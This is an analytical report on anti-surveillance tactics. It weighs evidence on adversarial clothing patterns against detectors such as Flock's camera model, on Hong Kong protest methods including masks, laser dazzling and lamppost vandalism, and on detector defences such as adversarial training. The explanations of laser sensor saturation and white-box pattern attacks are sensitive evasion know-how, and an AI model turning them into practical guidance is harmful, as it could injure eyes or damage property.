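A shirt is unlikely to fool the last two models, because the software crops it out before computing an embedding. The project's neck gaiter might do better, since it sits beside or over the face. The list also includes two versions of MTCNN and two of YOLOv5, so it is less varied than its length suggests. hamradio.my includes displaced bounding boxes among the project's goals, so a pattern could count as a success even if the camera still reported a person nearby.

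The most interesting of the eleven models came from a deployed camera. rawveg identifies it as a YOLOv5 file that Swearingen took from a camera by Flock Safety, whose number-plate readers stand in thousands of American communities. With the file, he could compute a white-box attack on a product in use, which academic researchers can rarely do. According to hamradio.my, patterns covering a whole garment hid simulated people from this model in 148 of 240 trials, or 61.7%. On the public version of YOLOv5, the figure was 90%. Both figures are second-hand, from a writer who admires the project. If the two are comparable, anyone who tested only the public version would badly overestimate how well the patterns work on the camera.

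### Subtracting the black shirt

The project's scoring is better than most of the publicity about it. Each pattern competes with a solid black garment that covers exactly the same area of the body, and the score is

$$\text{gain} = m_{\text{pattern}} - m_{\text{black}}$$

where $m$ is the share of simulated trials in which the detector misses the wearer. If the detector misses 65% of people in the pattern and 10% of people in black, the gain is 55 percentage points. The simulated people in the scoring trials are also different from the ones used to compute the pattern, and the project records the worst viewing angle instead of picking a flattering one.

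The 61.7% is probably the share missed before this subtraction, because a difference between two rates would not normally be reported as a count of trials. If the black garment scored 10%, as in the example, the pattern would account for about 52 points. Black is also an imperfect control. It may blend into a dark background, making the subtraction too large, and a black garment cannot show whether any loud print would have worked as well. Zhu and colleagues dealt with the second problem by testing a random arrangement of their own materials.

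A search this large can also overstate how well its best pattern works. If 1,000 patterns each hid the wearer half the time and each were tested in 240 trials, the best would score about 60% by luck alone. The usual remedy is to choose the best pattern on one set of trials and measure it on another. hamradio.my describes the 240 trials as held out, but it also reports that the project ranks its best patterns by their gain over black. If the ranking used the same trials, 61.7% is somewhat too high.

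Even if accurate, the 61.7% figure comes from still images on a computer. If frames were independent, a wearer whom the camera misses in 61.7% of frames would get through ten of them undetected less than 1% of the time. Real frames resemble one another, so the true chance is higher, but probably not high enough to rely on. Printed clothes have also usually done worse than simulated ones, by 9 to almost 30 percentage points in the white-box tests on clothing. With a loss of that size, a printed version would hide its wearer in between about a third and a half of frames. In *Project noRecognition*, Paganini (2026) also calls the results promising but notes significant gaps between simulation and real use.

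### A car in front of a Flock camera

For the project's first public test, Swearingen and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," he told TechCrunch, as TechSpot reported in August. Bitdefender notes that anyone watching the video would still see a car. The pattern was meant to stop the software from detecting a vehicle to record.

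The result looked more mixed once Donut Media's video came out. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes three stages:

1. With no wrap, the camera was more than 90% confident that it saw a vehicle. Swearingen says that it saves a photograph only at 75% or above, so the wrap had to lower the score by at least 15 points.
2. With the bodywork wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect at all.
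3. With the side windows wrapped too, the camera failed to trigger.

This is stronger evidence than a simulation in one respect, because the pattern had to work through a real lens, in real light and after the camera's own processing, and the software applied the threshold it uses on the road. The jump between the second and third stages also fits Li and colleagues' finding that covering more of the body can turn a weak attack into a strong one.

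But the demonstration lacked the control that Swearingen uses in simulation. Carscoops mentions a bare car and a patterned one, but no car in plain black wrap with its windows covered. Detectors probably recognise cars partly by their windows, so covering them with any material might have lowered the score. Carscoops also doesn't give the number of passes. If the camera missed the fully wrapped car just once, that is very weak evidence, because a wrap that works only 20% of the time could produce the same result.

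For people on foot, the test shows only that a computed pattern may be able to affect this camera. A pedestrian has to lower the score for "person" rather than "vehicle", and that score may have a different threshold. A shirt folds and swings, unlike sheet metal. It also leaves the head, arms and legs showing, whereas the team could cover nearly everything on the car that the detector might use. A person is also much smaller in the picture than a car at the same distance, so the camera captures less of the pattern.

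Cox (2026), in *Hackers Stole Flock’s Camera Software*, reported in September that a group had extracted Flock's camera software and that it tracks people as well as cars. Wieland (2026), in *Hackers Figured Out How Flock Camera Systems Actually Work*, makes the same point. Other researchers could use the extracted software to check the 61.7% figure, and the result would be relevant to the rest of the network if it runs the same file. No independent group seems to have published such a check, and Flock does not seem to have responded publicly to the demonstration. Donut Media gave a more candid account than the first announcement, but it also took part in the test.

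### Weckert's shirt and the cameras in Berlin

Simon Weckert, an artist, made his Digital Camouflage shirt in response to cameras that police installed at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square and underground station in Berlin. According to *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026), they are the city's first police-run cameras with object recognition. Weckert objects to the use of software to judge behaviour. He told Koebler that it can detect someone lying on the ground, so police could be sent to homeless people.

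Koebler tried the shirt himself in front of a camera connected to a large screen, where the software drew a green box around him and labelled him a person. The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of his body and came back when he took it away. He repeated this with the same result, which is decent evidence that the shirt caused the change. But he held the shirt up instead of wearing it, and he does not mention trying a plain one, which would also have hidden the outline of his torso.

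The demonstration ran on YOLO, an open-source family of detectors, and not on a Berlin police system, as Weckert makes clear in *Digital Camouflage* (2026). He writes that results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting, and that no outsider can check how a government system would react. Ravenscroft (2026), in *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*, nevertheless introduced the design as a shirt that "cannot be detected using AI video systems". Weckert also labels several pictures on his page as AI-generated, so an image of the shirt does not necessarily show a test.

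Weckert trained the shirt's pattern with the open-source system that Hu and colleagues released with AdvTexture. In tests by Huang and colleagues, printed AdvTexture worked almost perfectly at 2 m but mostly failed at 4 m. Weckert's version may do better, but a pattern made the same way could easily work in front of a demonstration screen and fail under a camera mounted high above a square.

To tell a punch from a hug, the police software may well estimate pose, meaning the position of the head and limbs. A pattern that removes a "person" box would not necessarily disrupt that. Weckert says the manufacturer's name is secret, and he reasonably treats this as an argument against the cameras, because the public cannot test what the city has bought. For the same reason, people who buy the shirt cannot know whether it works at Kottbusser Tor.

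### Face-matching products

There is even less evidence on commercial facial recognition. Price wrote in *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year (Kymberlee's version)* that Swearingen was testing patterns on the same model architectures that run inside Clearview AI, Axon body cameras and Palantir systems. She expected him to show ten models failing in a live demonstration at his talk. Her account describes tests on shared architectures, so it doesn't show that he had beaten the products themselves. Clearview sells face searches to police, and many officers wear Axon's cameras.

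An architecture is the design of a network, so two companies can both use ArcFace, train it on different photographs and end up with models that respond differently to the same pattern. Mamede and colleagues found that attacks on fake-face detectors can lose most of their effectiveness when transferred to another model, even one with the same backbone. Success on a public copy of ArcFace is therefore probably a poor guide to success on a vendor's version.

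For access control, the closest thing to a field trial is Petrelli and colleagues' test of their disguises at a mock gate. The walk and the gate were realistic, but the recognition software was open-source. A building's commercial system might use a better model, and it might also refuse entry to anyone whose face it cannot detect. A disguise that only prevents recognition, which is enough to get past a street camera, does not get a person through a locked door.

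Vendors say their products resist such attacks. After the Italian company Cap_able advertised knitwear against facial recognition, Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reported that NtechLab, which sells recognition software, said its system still worked. Both companies have a commercial interest in their claims. Both claims could be true if the knitwear disrupts some person detectors and NtechLab's software matches the uncovered face.

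### Clothing on sale

Cap_able's founder, Rachele Didero, told The Record in *Facial recognition’s latest foe* that she wanted clothes to have a function beyond fashion. The company's Manifesto Collection includes sweaters, hoodies, T-shirts and trousers. Adversarial Apparel promises more in *Anti-Surveillance T-Shirts*, an advertisement whose full title ends with the word "Untraceable". The company says its patterns disrupt facial recognition, body mapping and object detection. These tasks have different weaknesses, but the advertisement does not specify a camera, software version or success rate for any of them.

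The products' claims are harder to compare because the products do different things. *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (Yaacov, 2026) reports that European designers sell infrared lights and signal-blocking accessories as well as prints. An accessory that blocks radio signals may stop somebody from tracking a phone, but it doesn't affect a camera. At an earlier DEF CON, the designer Kate Rose launched clothes meant to confuse number-plate readers, according to Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion*. Such clothes could work as intended without making the wearer any less visible.

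In Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a reviewer tested such clothes against an actual product, a surveillance camera from the brand Imou, and they easily evaded its AI detection. They failed against a program that the reviewer had trained with Google's Teachable Machine to recognise human poses. The review is informal and gives no counts, but it shows that clothing can defeat the detector in one product and still fail against another kind of analysis. Weckert's shirt carries the same risk with the behaviour software in Berlin. Neither test involved identifying anybody, so the review does not support the claims about facial recognition.

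noRecognition has a complication of its own. Fast Company reports that the project generates a separate pattern for each buyer and keeps its strongest patterns off the internet, so that camera companies cannot train on them. Each garment is then a new and largely untested design. A good result for one buyer's hoodie would tell the next buyer little, unless Swearingen showed that patterns from his program perform consistently.

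Security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that such clothing is mostly "security theater", his term for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. He argues that nobody has grounds to trust the products without serious testing, and that even after testing, a new version of the recognition software may undo the effect. He does not want people to rely on them by mistake.

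His first reason is hard to dispute for most products on sale. Researchers have tested some patterns seriously, but a shop's print is usually a different pattern used against a different camera. His second reason is a fair warning but too strong as a prediction, because an update may not break a given pattern. AdvTexture did far worse on YOLOv12 than on the much older YOLOv3, while the pattern by Huang and colleagues did nearly as well on both. Buyers have no way to tell which of these patterns a garment resembles. The danger is greatest for people who would stay at home or cover their faces if they knew the shirt did not work.

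Many designers reply that the clothes are worth wearing even if they fail. Weckert calls his shirt a visible signal that not everyone consents to being read by machines, and writes that it is neither a tool for evading the police nor a promise of anonymity. Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, told the Guardian that adversarial clothing makes a public statement and encourages debate, though he also listed "the practicality of protection" among its benefits (Hill, 2026, *‘Adversarial clothing’*). Bell, a critic quoted by Schneier, says that none of the products are "tried and tested" but still values them as a visible sign of resistance.

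This is a fair defence of a shirt sold as a protest, which no more needs to blind a camera than a slogan T-shirt does, but not of one sold as protection, because the buyer has paid for protection and may take risks relying on it. The two purposes can also conflict, since a conspicuous garment is easy for a police officer to describe in a typed search. Vargas (2026), in *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don’t expect an invisibility cloak*, judges that for now the clothes work better as a statement than as reliable protection, and the evidence supports that. Weckert's message does depend a little on performance, though. He argues partly that a piece of fabric can defeat a widely used detector, and that argument would lose much of its force if a plain bedsheet did the same.

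### What a field test would need

A credible test would use a product that police or businesses already use, and the report would state the software version, the threshold and what counted as success. A claim such as "it beat a Flock camera" could refer to very different systems before and after an update. For a person on foot, the useful measure is whether they can complete a whole pass without the system recording a person or raising an alert.

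Each volunteer would walk the same route in ordinary clothes, the patterned garment, a plain garment of the same cut and a random print with similar colours. The order should vary so that fading light or practice at the route does not favour one outfit. Cameras in service can fail often even when nobody is trying to fool them. The city of Roseville in California reported that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time, according to Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*. Reading a plate is harder than noticing a car, but when errors are this frequent, a missing record is weak evidence that a pattern worked.

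The number of passes needed depends on how large an effect the testers want to detect. In the National Physical Laboratory's trial of Corsight's facial recognition, the system missed about 11% of passes by listed people at a threshold of 55, though nobody was trying to hide. If a pattern raised that to 20%, testers would need about 250 passes in the pattern and 250 in the plain garment for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If it raised the miss rate to 62%, about fifteen passes in each would probably be enough to show that it has some effect, and a demonstration team could do those in an afternoon.

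Hundreds of passes by one person would still show only that the garment works on that person. The volunteers should differ in height, build, skin colour and mobility, and some should carry bags or walk in a group. The laboratory's trial had 401 volunteers, so large tests are possible when somebody pays for them. The testers should fix the number of passes in advance and report every one, including those in which the pattern made no difference. Viewers learned more from the failed second stage in Donut Media's video than from the success in the announcement.

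They should also keep the footage, as Petrelli and colleagues did, and rerun it after each software update. That would test Schneier's second objection, as long as the update didn't change the camera's own image processing. Someone with no stake in the clothes or the cameras should run the test, and the camera maker should have a chance to reply before publication.

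## Reports from protests: lasers, masks, umbrellas and face paint

Protesters who don't want cameras to identify them have mostly covered their faces, blocked the view or broken the equipment. There seems to be no confirmed protest where large numbers of people wore computed patterns. The best-documented resistance to cameras took place in Hong Kong in 2019 and 2020, where demonstrators wore masks, opened umbrellas in front of cameras, shone laser pointers and cut down "smart" lampposts. Reporters and courts recorded in detail what people did and how the authorities responded. It is much less clear whether any of this defeated facial recognition, because it is uncertain whether the police used it on the crowds.

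### What Hong Kong's police could do with a face

The Hong Kong protests grew in June 2019 out of opposition to a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. According to Privacy International's *Facial recognition increases risk for Hong Kong street protesters*, police came to treat every protest as an illegal assembly, punishable by up to ten years in prison. A protester who got away in the crowd could still be arrested later if a camera had recorded their face.

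That June, the government said that none of its departments, including the police, had used or tested automated facial recognition in its CCTV systems. The police refused to release any documents about their use of the technology, partly for security reasons. BuzzFeed News reporters reviewed hundreds of pages of government contract records for *Facial Recognition And Undercover Cops* and found facial recognition in identity cards, in passports and at one border crossing. The requirements for the new identity cards included software that could recognise faces in live video. The Immigration Department said it did not share its database with the police, though the law has exemptions for preventing and detecting crime.

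Bloomberg later reported that the Australian company iOmniscient had supplied the police with facial recognition for at least three years, according to Biometric Update's *Hong Kong police facial recognition contract with iOmniscient reported by Bloomberg*. Bloomberg's sources said it was unclear whether the police were using the software to identify protesters. The report and the government's denial could both be true if the police ran the software on photographs or recorded footage rather than as part of the CCTV system.

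Sam Samuels, a surveillance specialist and former British police officer, told BuzzFeed News that police evidence teams could be taking high-resolution photographs of protest crowds. With one good picture of a face, they could search any database they had access to.

### Covered faces and other traces

By July 2019 many protesters wore masks to thwart police cameras. *In Hong Kong Protests, Faces Become Weapons* (Mozur, 2019) reported that police officers also wanted anonymity, because protesters were trying to identify them. Umbrellas blocked security cameras, protected people from tear gas and hid those who were painting slogans or unscrewing railings, according to CNN's *Why protests are becoming increasingly faceless* (2019). Some protesters attacked the cameras. Fortune (2019) reported that after a night of protest, cameras in subway stations were often smashed, black with paint or hanging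 from their wires.

An umbrella blocks only one camera at a time, and people in a crowd carry cameras of their own. In August the police confirmed for the first time that they had undercover officers among the protesters. BuzzFeed News describes an arrest in which a man in a yellow hard hat and black shirt, the protesters' usual outfit, pinned down a bleeding demonstrator as part of an undercover operation. It was easy for the police to join the protesters because they wore similar clothes to be hard to tell apart on video. Fear of infiltrators led protesters at the airport to assault and hold two men they suspected of spying, one of whom turned out to be a reporter for a Chinese state newspaper.

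Many protesters also worried about being traced by means other than their faces. Hong Kong's Octopus travel cards store personal data and a record of use, so people bought single-journey tickets and left spare ones taped to the machines for others. CNN also mentions new SIM cards and code names. Police arrested the administrator of a group on Telegram, a messaging app, and a mask would not have prevented that. Samuels thought that a protester who wanted to be anonymous would need to cover their face and also leave their phone at home. During the 2022 protests, mainland police reportedly traced some people through their phones despite their face coverings.

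### The smart lampposts

Hong Kong planned to install about 400 lampposts with sensors and cameras, starting with 50 in two districts of Kowloon. Officials said they would collect data on traffic, weather and air quality. In July 2019, Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that three functions would stay switched off because of public concern: measuring vehicle speeds by Bluetooth, identifying types of car through licence plates, and filming places where people dump industrial waste. The government said the lampposts had no facial recognition and that it would not share their data with others for facial recognition.

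Many people did not believe the Hong Kong government's claim that the lampposts could not recognise faces. On 24 August, thousands were expected at a march in Kwun Tong that was partly about the lampposts, and some marchers carried signs reading "Facial recognition equals extradition". A few tried to cover the lampposts with tape. Others sawed some down, and one became part of a barricade. Protesters damaged about 20 lampposts that day, according to the South China Morning Post, and a contractor then withdrew from the project, citing threats to its staff. The government condemned the damage and repeated its claim.

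There is no good evidence that the government was lying about this, so the attack probably didn't defeat any facial recognition. But it may have led to changes in the lampposts. The Standard's *Panel proposes smart lampposts stripped of cams Bluetooth* reported that a technical panel later recommended replacing their cameras and Bluetooth detectors to ease privacy concerns. It is unclear how much the attack contributed, since officials had already disabled three functions before it happened.

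New software can also add facial recognition to existing cameras. In recent years the Hong Kong police have been building a camera network called SmartView. Facia, a vendor of facial recognition, says the network has more than 3,000 cameras and that the police are adding facial recognition to it. Facia is a weak source, but its claim is consistent with the report that the police want the technology on 60,000 cameras by 2028. Protesters using methods that seemed to work in 2019 would face a different system today.

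### The ban on face coverings

On 4 October 2019 the Hong Kong government used a colonial-era emergency law to ban face coverings at public gatherings from midnight. Anyone who wore a covering that prevented identification, without a reasonable excuse, committed an offence. Police could order people to remove a mask, and could remove it by force if they refused.

Twenty-four current and former legislators and the veteran activist Leung Kwok-hung challenged Hong Kong's mask ban. The three courts that heard the case disagreed, according to the Hong Kong Department of Justice's *Kwok Wing Hang and Others v Chief Executive in Council and Another* (2020).

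| Part of the law | Court of First Instance, November 2019 | Court of Appeal, April 2020 | Court of Final Appeal, December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to make emergency rules on grounds of public danger | Invalid | Valid | Valid |
| Ban at unauthorised gatherings | Invalid | Valid | Valid |
| Ban at lawful meetings and marches | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
| Police power to remove masks | Invalid | Invalid | Not appealed |

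The courts disagreed about whether the government could ban masks at legal, peaceful marches. The Court of Appeal thought this went too far. The Court of Final Appeal held that peaceful marches can turn violent, and that a ban meant to prevent violence has to apply before the violence starts. It also held that masks embolden people to break the law and make those who do harder to catch. The judges accepted that someone might cover their face to express a view or protect their privacy, but considered the restriction fairly minor because people can still demonstrate with their faces uncovered.

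This last argument is weaker if cameras can identify everyone whose face is uncovered. A person who fears losing their job over a lawful march may then have to either hide their identity or not attend. But the court had evidence that violence by masked people was escalating, and bystanders and shopkeepers also had an interest in the police being able to identify those people. The ban exempted people with a reasonable excuse.

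People kept wearing masks after the ban, and Biometric Update reported at least 90 arrests for breaking it in its first weeks. A mask that might prevent identification later could now get its wearer arrested on the spot. Then the pandemic made masks normal. Ma (2021) notes the irony in the subtitle of *Hong Kong*, reminding readers to wear a mask for COVID-19 even though the court has just upheld the ban. England and Wales have a narrower rule, the section 60AA order, which applies only to a particular area.

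### Lasers, and what people claimed for them

Protesters had begun aiming lasers at police officers by 21 June 2019, but the practice spread after 6 August, when police arrested Keith Fong, a student union president, for carrying ten laser pointers. Fong said they were for stargazing. At a press conference, police called them "laser guns" and held one on a newspaper at close range until the paper began to smoke. Leung, Lo and Yeo, in *Hong Kong police defend arrest of Baptist University student leader*, report that a lawmaker and several professors objected, saying the pointers were legal to buy and nobody had shown intent to hurt people. The evening after the arrest, protesters covered the dome of the Hong Kong Space Museum with laser beams at a "stargazing" rally, which Cheng (2019) had reported in advance. Some aimed dozens of lasers at a newspaper and failed to set it alight. The police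 released Fong two days after his arrest.

There is good evidence that protesters in Hong Kong dazzled people and cameras with lasers. Hong Kong Free Press reported that demonstrators often shone lasers at officers and surveillance cameras during clashes. A police superintendent said that lasers had injured officers and damaged the sensors of some police video cameras. PetaPixel's *Hong Kong Protester Lasers Are Frying Photographers' Cameras* (2019) reported that press photographers' sensors were damaged too, so lasers could also damage the equipment of people who were recording the police.

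A viral tweet, repeated by news outlets, claimed that protesters were using lasers to avoid facial recognition in "a cyber war against Chinese artificial intelligence". For this to be true, a camera connected to facial recognition would have had to be watching, the beam would have had to hit its lens while a protester's face was in view, and no other camera could have captured that face clearly. Nobody seems to have established even the first condition. Samuels thought the lasers were probably just blocking the view and making it hard for police to get clear photographs. That could well prevent a match, as an umbrella does, but without fooling the recognition software.

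### How a laser affects a camera

A camera sensor is a grid of pixels, each of which collects electric charge as light falls on it during an exposure. A pixel can hold only so much charge, and any more light makes no difference to the value it records:

$$\text{recorded value} = \min(\text{light from the scene} + \text{light from the laser},\ \text{capacity})$$

Suppose each camera pixel can record at most 100 units of light, and a face gives 40 units while the wall behind it gives 60. If stray laser light adds 20 units to both, the camera records 60 and 80, and the face still stands out. If the laser adds 200, both pixels record 100 and the face disappears into a blank white or coloured patch, an effect called saturation, or dazzle. No software can recover the difference between face and wall from that one image, because the sensor never recorded it.

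A laser can dazzle a larger part of the image than the very small spot where the lens focuses the beam, because some light scatters inside the lens. *Laser Safety Calculations for Imaging Sensors* (2019) explains that this scattering largely determines the size of the dazzled area when the beam is strong. Dirt, grease and scratches on the lens add halos and streaks, as Peng, Gemar and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning to See Through Flare*. A coloured filter is only a partial defence, because it blocks particular wavelengths and lasers come in nearly every visible colour.

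Dazzle can hide an object from a detector. In *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), researchers placed a laser under a real stop sign and pointed it into a camera of the kind used on cars. The detector missed the sign and labelled a building as a train. When they turned on the camera's high dynamic range mode, the detector found the sign again. Many cameras already have such a mode, which typically combines long and short exposures. In the example above, an exposure one tenth as long would record 24 units for the face and 26 for the wall, so the two would differ again. The researchers tested only one sign on one rig, and a stronger beam might have overwhelmed both exposures.

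A laser dazzles a camera only while the beam is on the lens, because each frame is a new exposure. At 30 frames a second, a hand-held beam that crosses the lens for a tenth of a second spoils about three frames. The surveillance research group IPVM tested lasers on three kinds of security camera in September 2019 and found it easy to blind a camera briefly but hard to hold a beam on it by hand. *Laser pointer use during protests*, a guide on a laser-safety website, describes the tests and adds that protesters usually can't see the camera's picture, so they don't know whether they have succeeded.

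According to Peng and colleagues, the light needed to permanently damage a silicon sensor is typically a million to a billion times what is needed to saturate it. The damage often appears as dark spots, or as lines where a whole row of pixels has failed, and the rest of the sensor may keep working. IPVM damaged sensors but found it much harder to make a camera useless for surveillance. A police camera with a few dead pixels could still record a recognisable face.

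The most striking report of success comes from Chile, where demonstrators in November 2019 aimed dozens of lasers at a drone they took for a police drone. Video shows it wavering and then coming down. Nobody outside its operators knows whether the light blinded the camera or the pilot decided to land. Either way, the drone stopped filming, but that doesn't show whether it was recognising faces.

### The danger to eyes

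Like a camera lens, the lens of the eye focuses a laser beam onto a tiny area, in this case part of the retina, where the heat can destroy cells. German doctors documented 111 cases of acute and permanent injury from laser pointers, and in more than half of them vision remained poor even with glasses, according to Optometry Today's *Spike in laser pointer eye injuries* (2018). The American Academy of Ophthalmology warns that blinking does not protect enough against high-powered handheld lasers. British eye doctors are still trying to find out how common such injuries are, and the protocol for the Royal College of Ophthalmologists' *Retinal injuries from handheld laser devices* (2025) asks them to report every new case. The injuries typically damage the macula, the part of the retina that gives sharp central vision.

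Evidence that lasers have caused lasting eye injuries at protests is weaker than officials have sometimes suggested. During the protests in Portland, Oregon, in July 2020, a federal spokesperson said that three officers might not recover their sight. Two weeks later, another federal official testified that officers had suffered 113 eye injuries, some causing days of blindness, but that all the officers had so far recovered. According to the laser-safety guide, there were no known cases of proven permanent injury to an officer at a protest as of September 2020. The guide argues that distance, movement and shaking hands make such an injury unlikely.

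That is some reassurance about what happened, but it doesn't show that the practice is safe. People in a crowd can't judge how powerful a laser is, and the labels are often wrong. A beam aimed at a camera on an officer's chest or on a van is also likely to cross somebody's face. Being blinded in a moving crowd, and staying blind for days, is a serious harm even if the eye heals.

### What the courts did about lasers

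The police responded to lasers mostly with arrests. On 21 September 2019 officers searched a 16-year-old boy near a railway station and found a laser pointer, a hiking pole, a modified umbrella, a helmet and protective gear. In November he became the first person convicted over a laser pointer at the protests. According to Lau, in *Boy, 16, is first to be convicted of possessing laser pointer*, the magistrate ruled that a pointer is not a weapon in itself but can become one depending on the circumstances and intent. He sent the boy to a rehabilitation centre.

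On appeal in May 2020, the defence said there was no evidence that the boy had used the laser, and that he might have wanted to point it at buildings. The judge called peaceful use "a fanciful notion" and inferred from the protective gear that he meant to hurt people or cause them discomfort. This inference is harsh, because someone who expected rubber bullets would also wear a helmet, and protesters had already used lasers peacefully to light up the Space Museum. But officers were regularly facing lasers by then, and courts could do little to prevent injuries if they waited for proof that one had happened.

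Shining an ordinary light at police could also lead to a conviction. A teenager named Mak was convicted after shining a torch at officers, but a High Court judge quashed the conviction because he might have done it for fun. The Court of Final Appeal restored it in July 2023, according to RTHK's *Govt wins fight to jail teen who shone torch at police* (2023). A man at the protest had given Mak the torch, and others beside Mak had shone the same torch and a laser pointer at officers. The court concluded that Mak had intended to take part in an unlawful assembly.

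Los Angeles took a simpler approach in November 2020 and added all lasers to its list of items banned at demonstrations. This is easier to enforce than a ban on patterned shirts would be, because a visible beam leads back to the person holding the laser. Someone who uses a laser to stay anonymous therefore also shows nearby police where they are.

### Face paint

Paint and makeup come closest to adversarial patterns, though protesters have generally worn designs drawn by eye rather than computed. In early 2020, privacy campaigners in London wore dazzle makeup to protest against the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition. Police in Moscow reportedly detained activists over face paint the same year.

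We can't tell from either case whether the paint affected a match. A person may have been detained simply because an officer noticed the stripes on their face. Even the computed chevrons that Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested did not prevent most matches, so improvised paint probably gives little protection from a modern system. It may still have worked very well as a way to draw attention to the cameras.

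### Blocking and breaking Flock cameras

In the United States, the main target in 2026 has been Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) describes Brady O'Rourke of Crystal, Minnesota, who goes out a few times a week and holds a yellow sign on the end of a roof rake in front of a camera. He got the idea from a man in Florida who did the same with a pool skimmer. Iranian protesters also reportedly covered surveillance cameras in 2022.

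O'Rourke's sign has advantages over the patterned car that Swearingen and Donut Media drove past a Flock camera. It protects every driver who passes, and he can see that it works, but it works only while he is there.

Other people have stolen the cameras, sawed them down, painted them, shot them and driven into them. Anderson found local news reports of vandalism in at least 36 states. Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, says people who do this may not realise they are committing a felony, and that anyone with concerns should go to their city council. The campaign group DeFlock counts more than 130,000 automated plate readers of all brands on American streets, so even a thousand broken cameras would be less than 1% of the total, and cities can replace them.

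Going to the council has probably achieved more. DeFlock says at least 100 cities have switched off their cameras or cancelled contracts with Flock or similar companies. In August Flock shortened how long it recommends keeping data and began cutting off officers who appear to misuse the system, which some had used to stalk former partners. Vandalism and signs on poles may have helped by keeping the issue in the news, but other opponents had been making the same complaints at meetings, and nobody has separated the effects. Councils that cancel also lose a tool that police say helps them find stolen cars and missing people, and that a preliminary study suggests deters car theft.

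### Why protesters have not used computed patterns at scale

The reports from Hong Kong, Chile and the United States describe improvised methods and show no sign of computed patterns being used in large numbers. Some people have surely worn adversarial clothing to demonstrations. But even a group of noRecognition's buyers marching together would not test a single design, because each has a different pattern.

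Protesters have sensible reasons to prefer other methods to computed patterns. In Hong Kong they had to worry about undercover officers, police photographers and people who might post their picture online. A computed pattern would fool none of them. Protesters also didn't know which software the police had, if any, so they couldn't test a pattern against it. A gas mask hides the face and also keeps out tear gas. Computed patterns improved a great deal after 2020, so the fact that protesters didn't use them in 2019 is weak evidence of whether they will in future.

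### Who ends up in the record

Protest reports are also a biased sample, because a disguise that fails may lead to an arrest, a trial and a news story, while one that works leads to none of these. Someone who counted only court cases could easily conclude that masks are useless.

Suppose 10,000 people attend a march, 9,000 of them masked, and police later identify 90 masked people and 50 bare-faced ones from the footage. The police identified 1% of the masked marchers and 5% of the others, so masked marchers were one fifth as likely to be identified, even though they made up almost two thirds of those identified. To judge whether masks helped, one needs to know how many people wore masks and escaped identification, and nobody collected that number in Hong Kong.

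Even those two rates could be misleading. People who plan to break windows may be more likely to wear masks, and the police will try harder to identify them, which would make masks look less effective than they are. Masks can also seem more effective than they are, because someone who marched in a mask and never heard from the police may credit the mask when nobody was looking for them.

Arrest totals don't help much either. Privacy International puts arrests at more than 2,000 by October 2019, but many of those people were caught in the street, and the total doesn't show how many the police found through cameras. The laser cases have the same limitation. Officers found the 16-year-old's pointer by searching his bag and clothes near a station, so his case, one of the best-documented prosecutions of the protests, provides no evidence about whether a laser can hide anyone from a camera.

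## How defenders adapt, and how fast

A disguise that works today may fail once camera operators learn about it. They can retrain the detector, blur suspicious patterns before the image reaches it, or add a second model or another kind of sensor. In laboratory tests, the best defences restore much of a detector's lost accuracy, even when the attacker knows how they work. Much less evidence exists about how quickly such defences reach cameras on the street.

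### Retraining the detector

The obvious response to a known pattern is to add pictures of it to the training data. A 2021 method called Ad-YOLO teaches the detector that a patch is a kind of object, so that it can report a patch and a person in the same place. *PBCAT* rebuilt this method on Faster R-CNN, then computed new patches to fool the retrained detector. It measured average precision (AP), which is 100% if a detector finds everyone and draws no false boxes. Patches of the 2019 type cut the ordinary detector's AP from 96% to 37%, and Ad-YOLO raised it only to 39%. The retraining also lowered AP on pictures without a patch from 96% to 90%.

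Training on a larger collection of patterns helps more, at least until the attacker reacts. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, collected 94,000 images containing 94 kinds of patch. They used 60% of the images to retrain Ad-YOLO and two other programs that find patches, and average precision (AP) rose by 15 points on average across seven attacks. Training on known patterns can also help against new ones, but not reliably. The training images did not include two of the seven attacks, a T-shirt pattern and a cloak pattern from 2020. With one program, SAC, AP against the cloak pattern rose from 4% to 71%, but with Ad-YOLO it rose only from 18% to 22%.

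Adversarial training uses no fixed collection. At every step, the program computes a fresh attack against the current version of the model and then adjusts the model to resist it:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the detector with weights $\theta$, $x$ is a training photograph, $y$ is the set of correct boxes, $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the photograph, and $L$ measures the detector's error. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the largest error the attacker can cause by choosing $\delta$.

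PBCAT, which Li, Zhu and colleagues presented in 2025, adapts this to patches and clothing. In each training photograph, the program does the following:

1. It chooses a random position for a patch on an object, usually near the middle.
2. It divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half where changes would affect the detector most.
3. It adds faint noise to the whole picture, changing each pixel by at most 1.6% of the full range.
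4. It adjusts the detector to find the object anyway.

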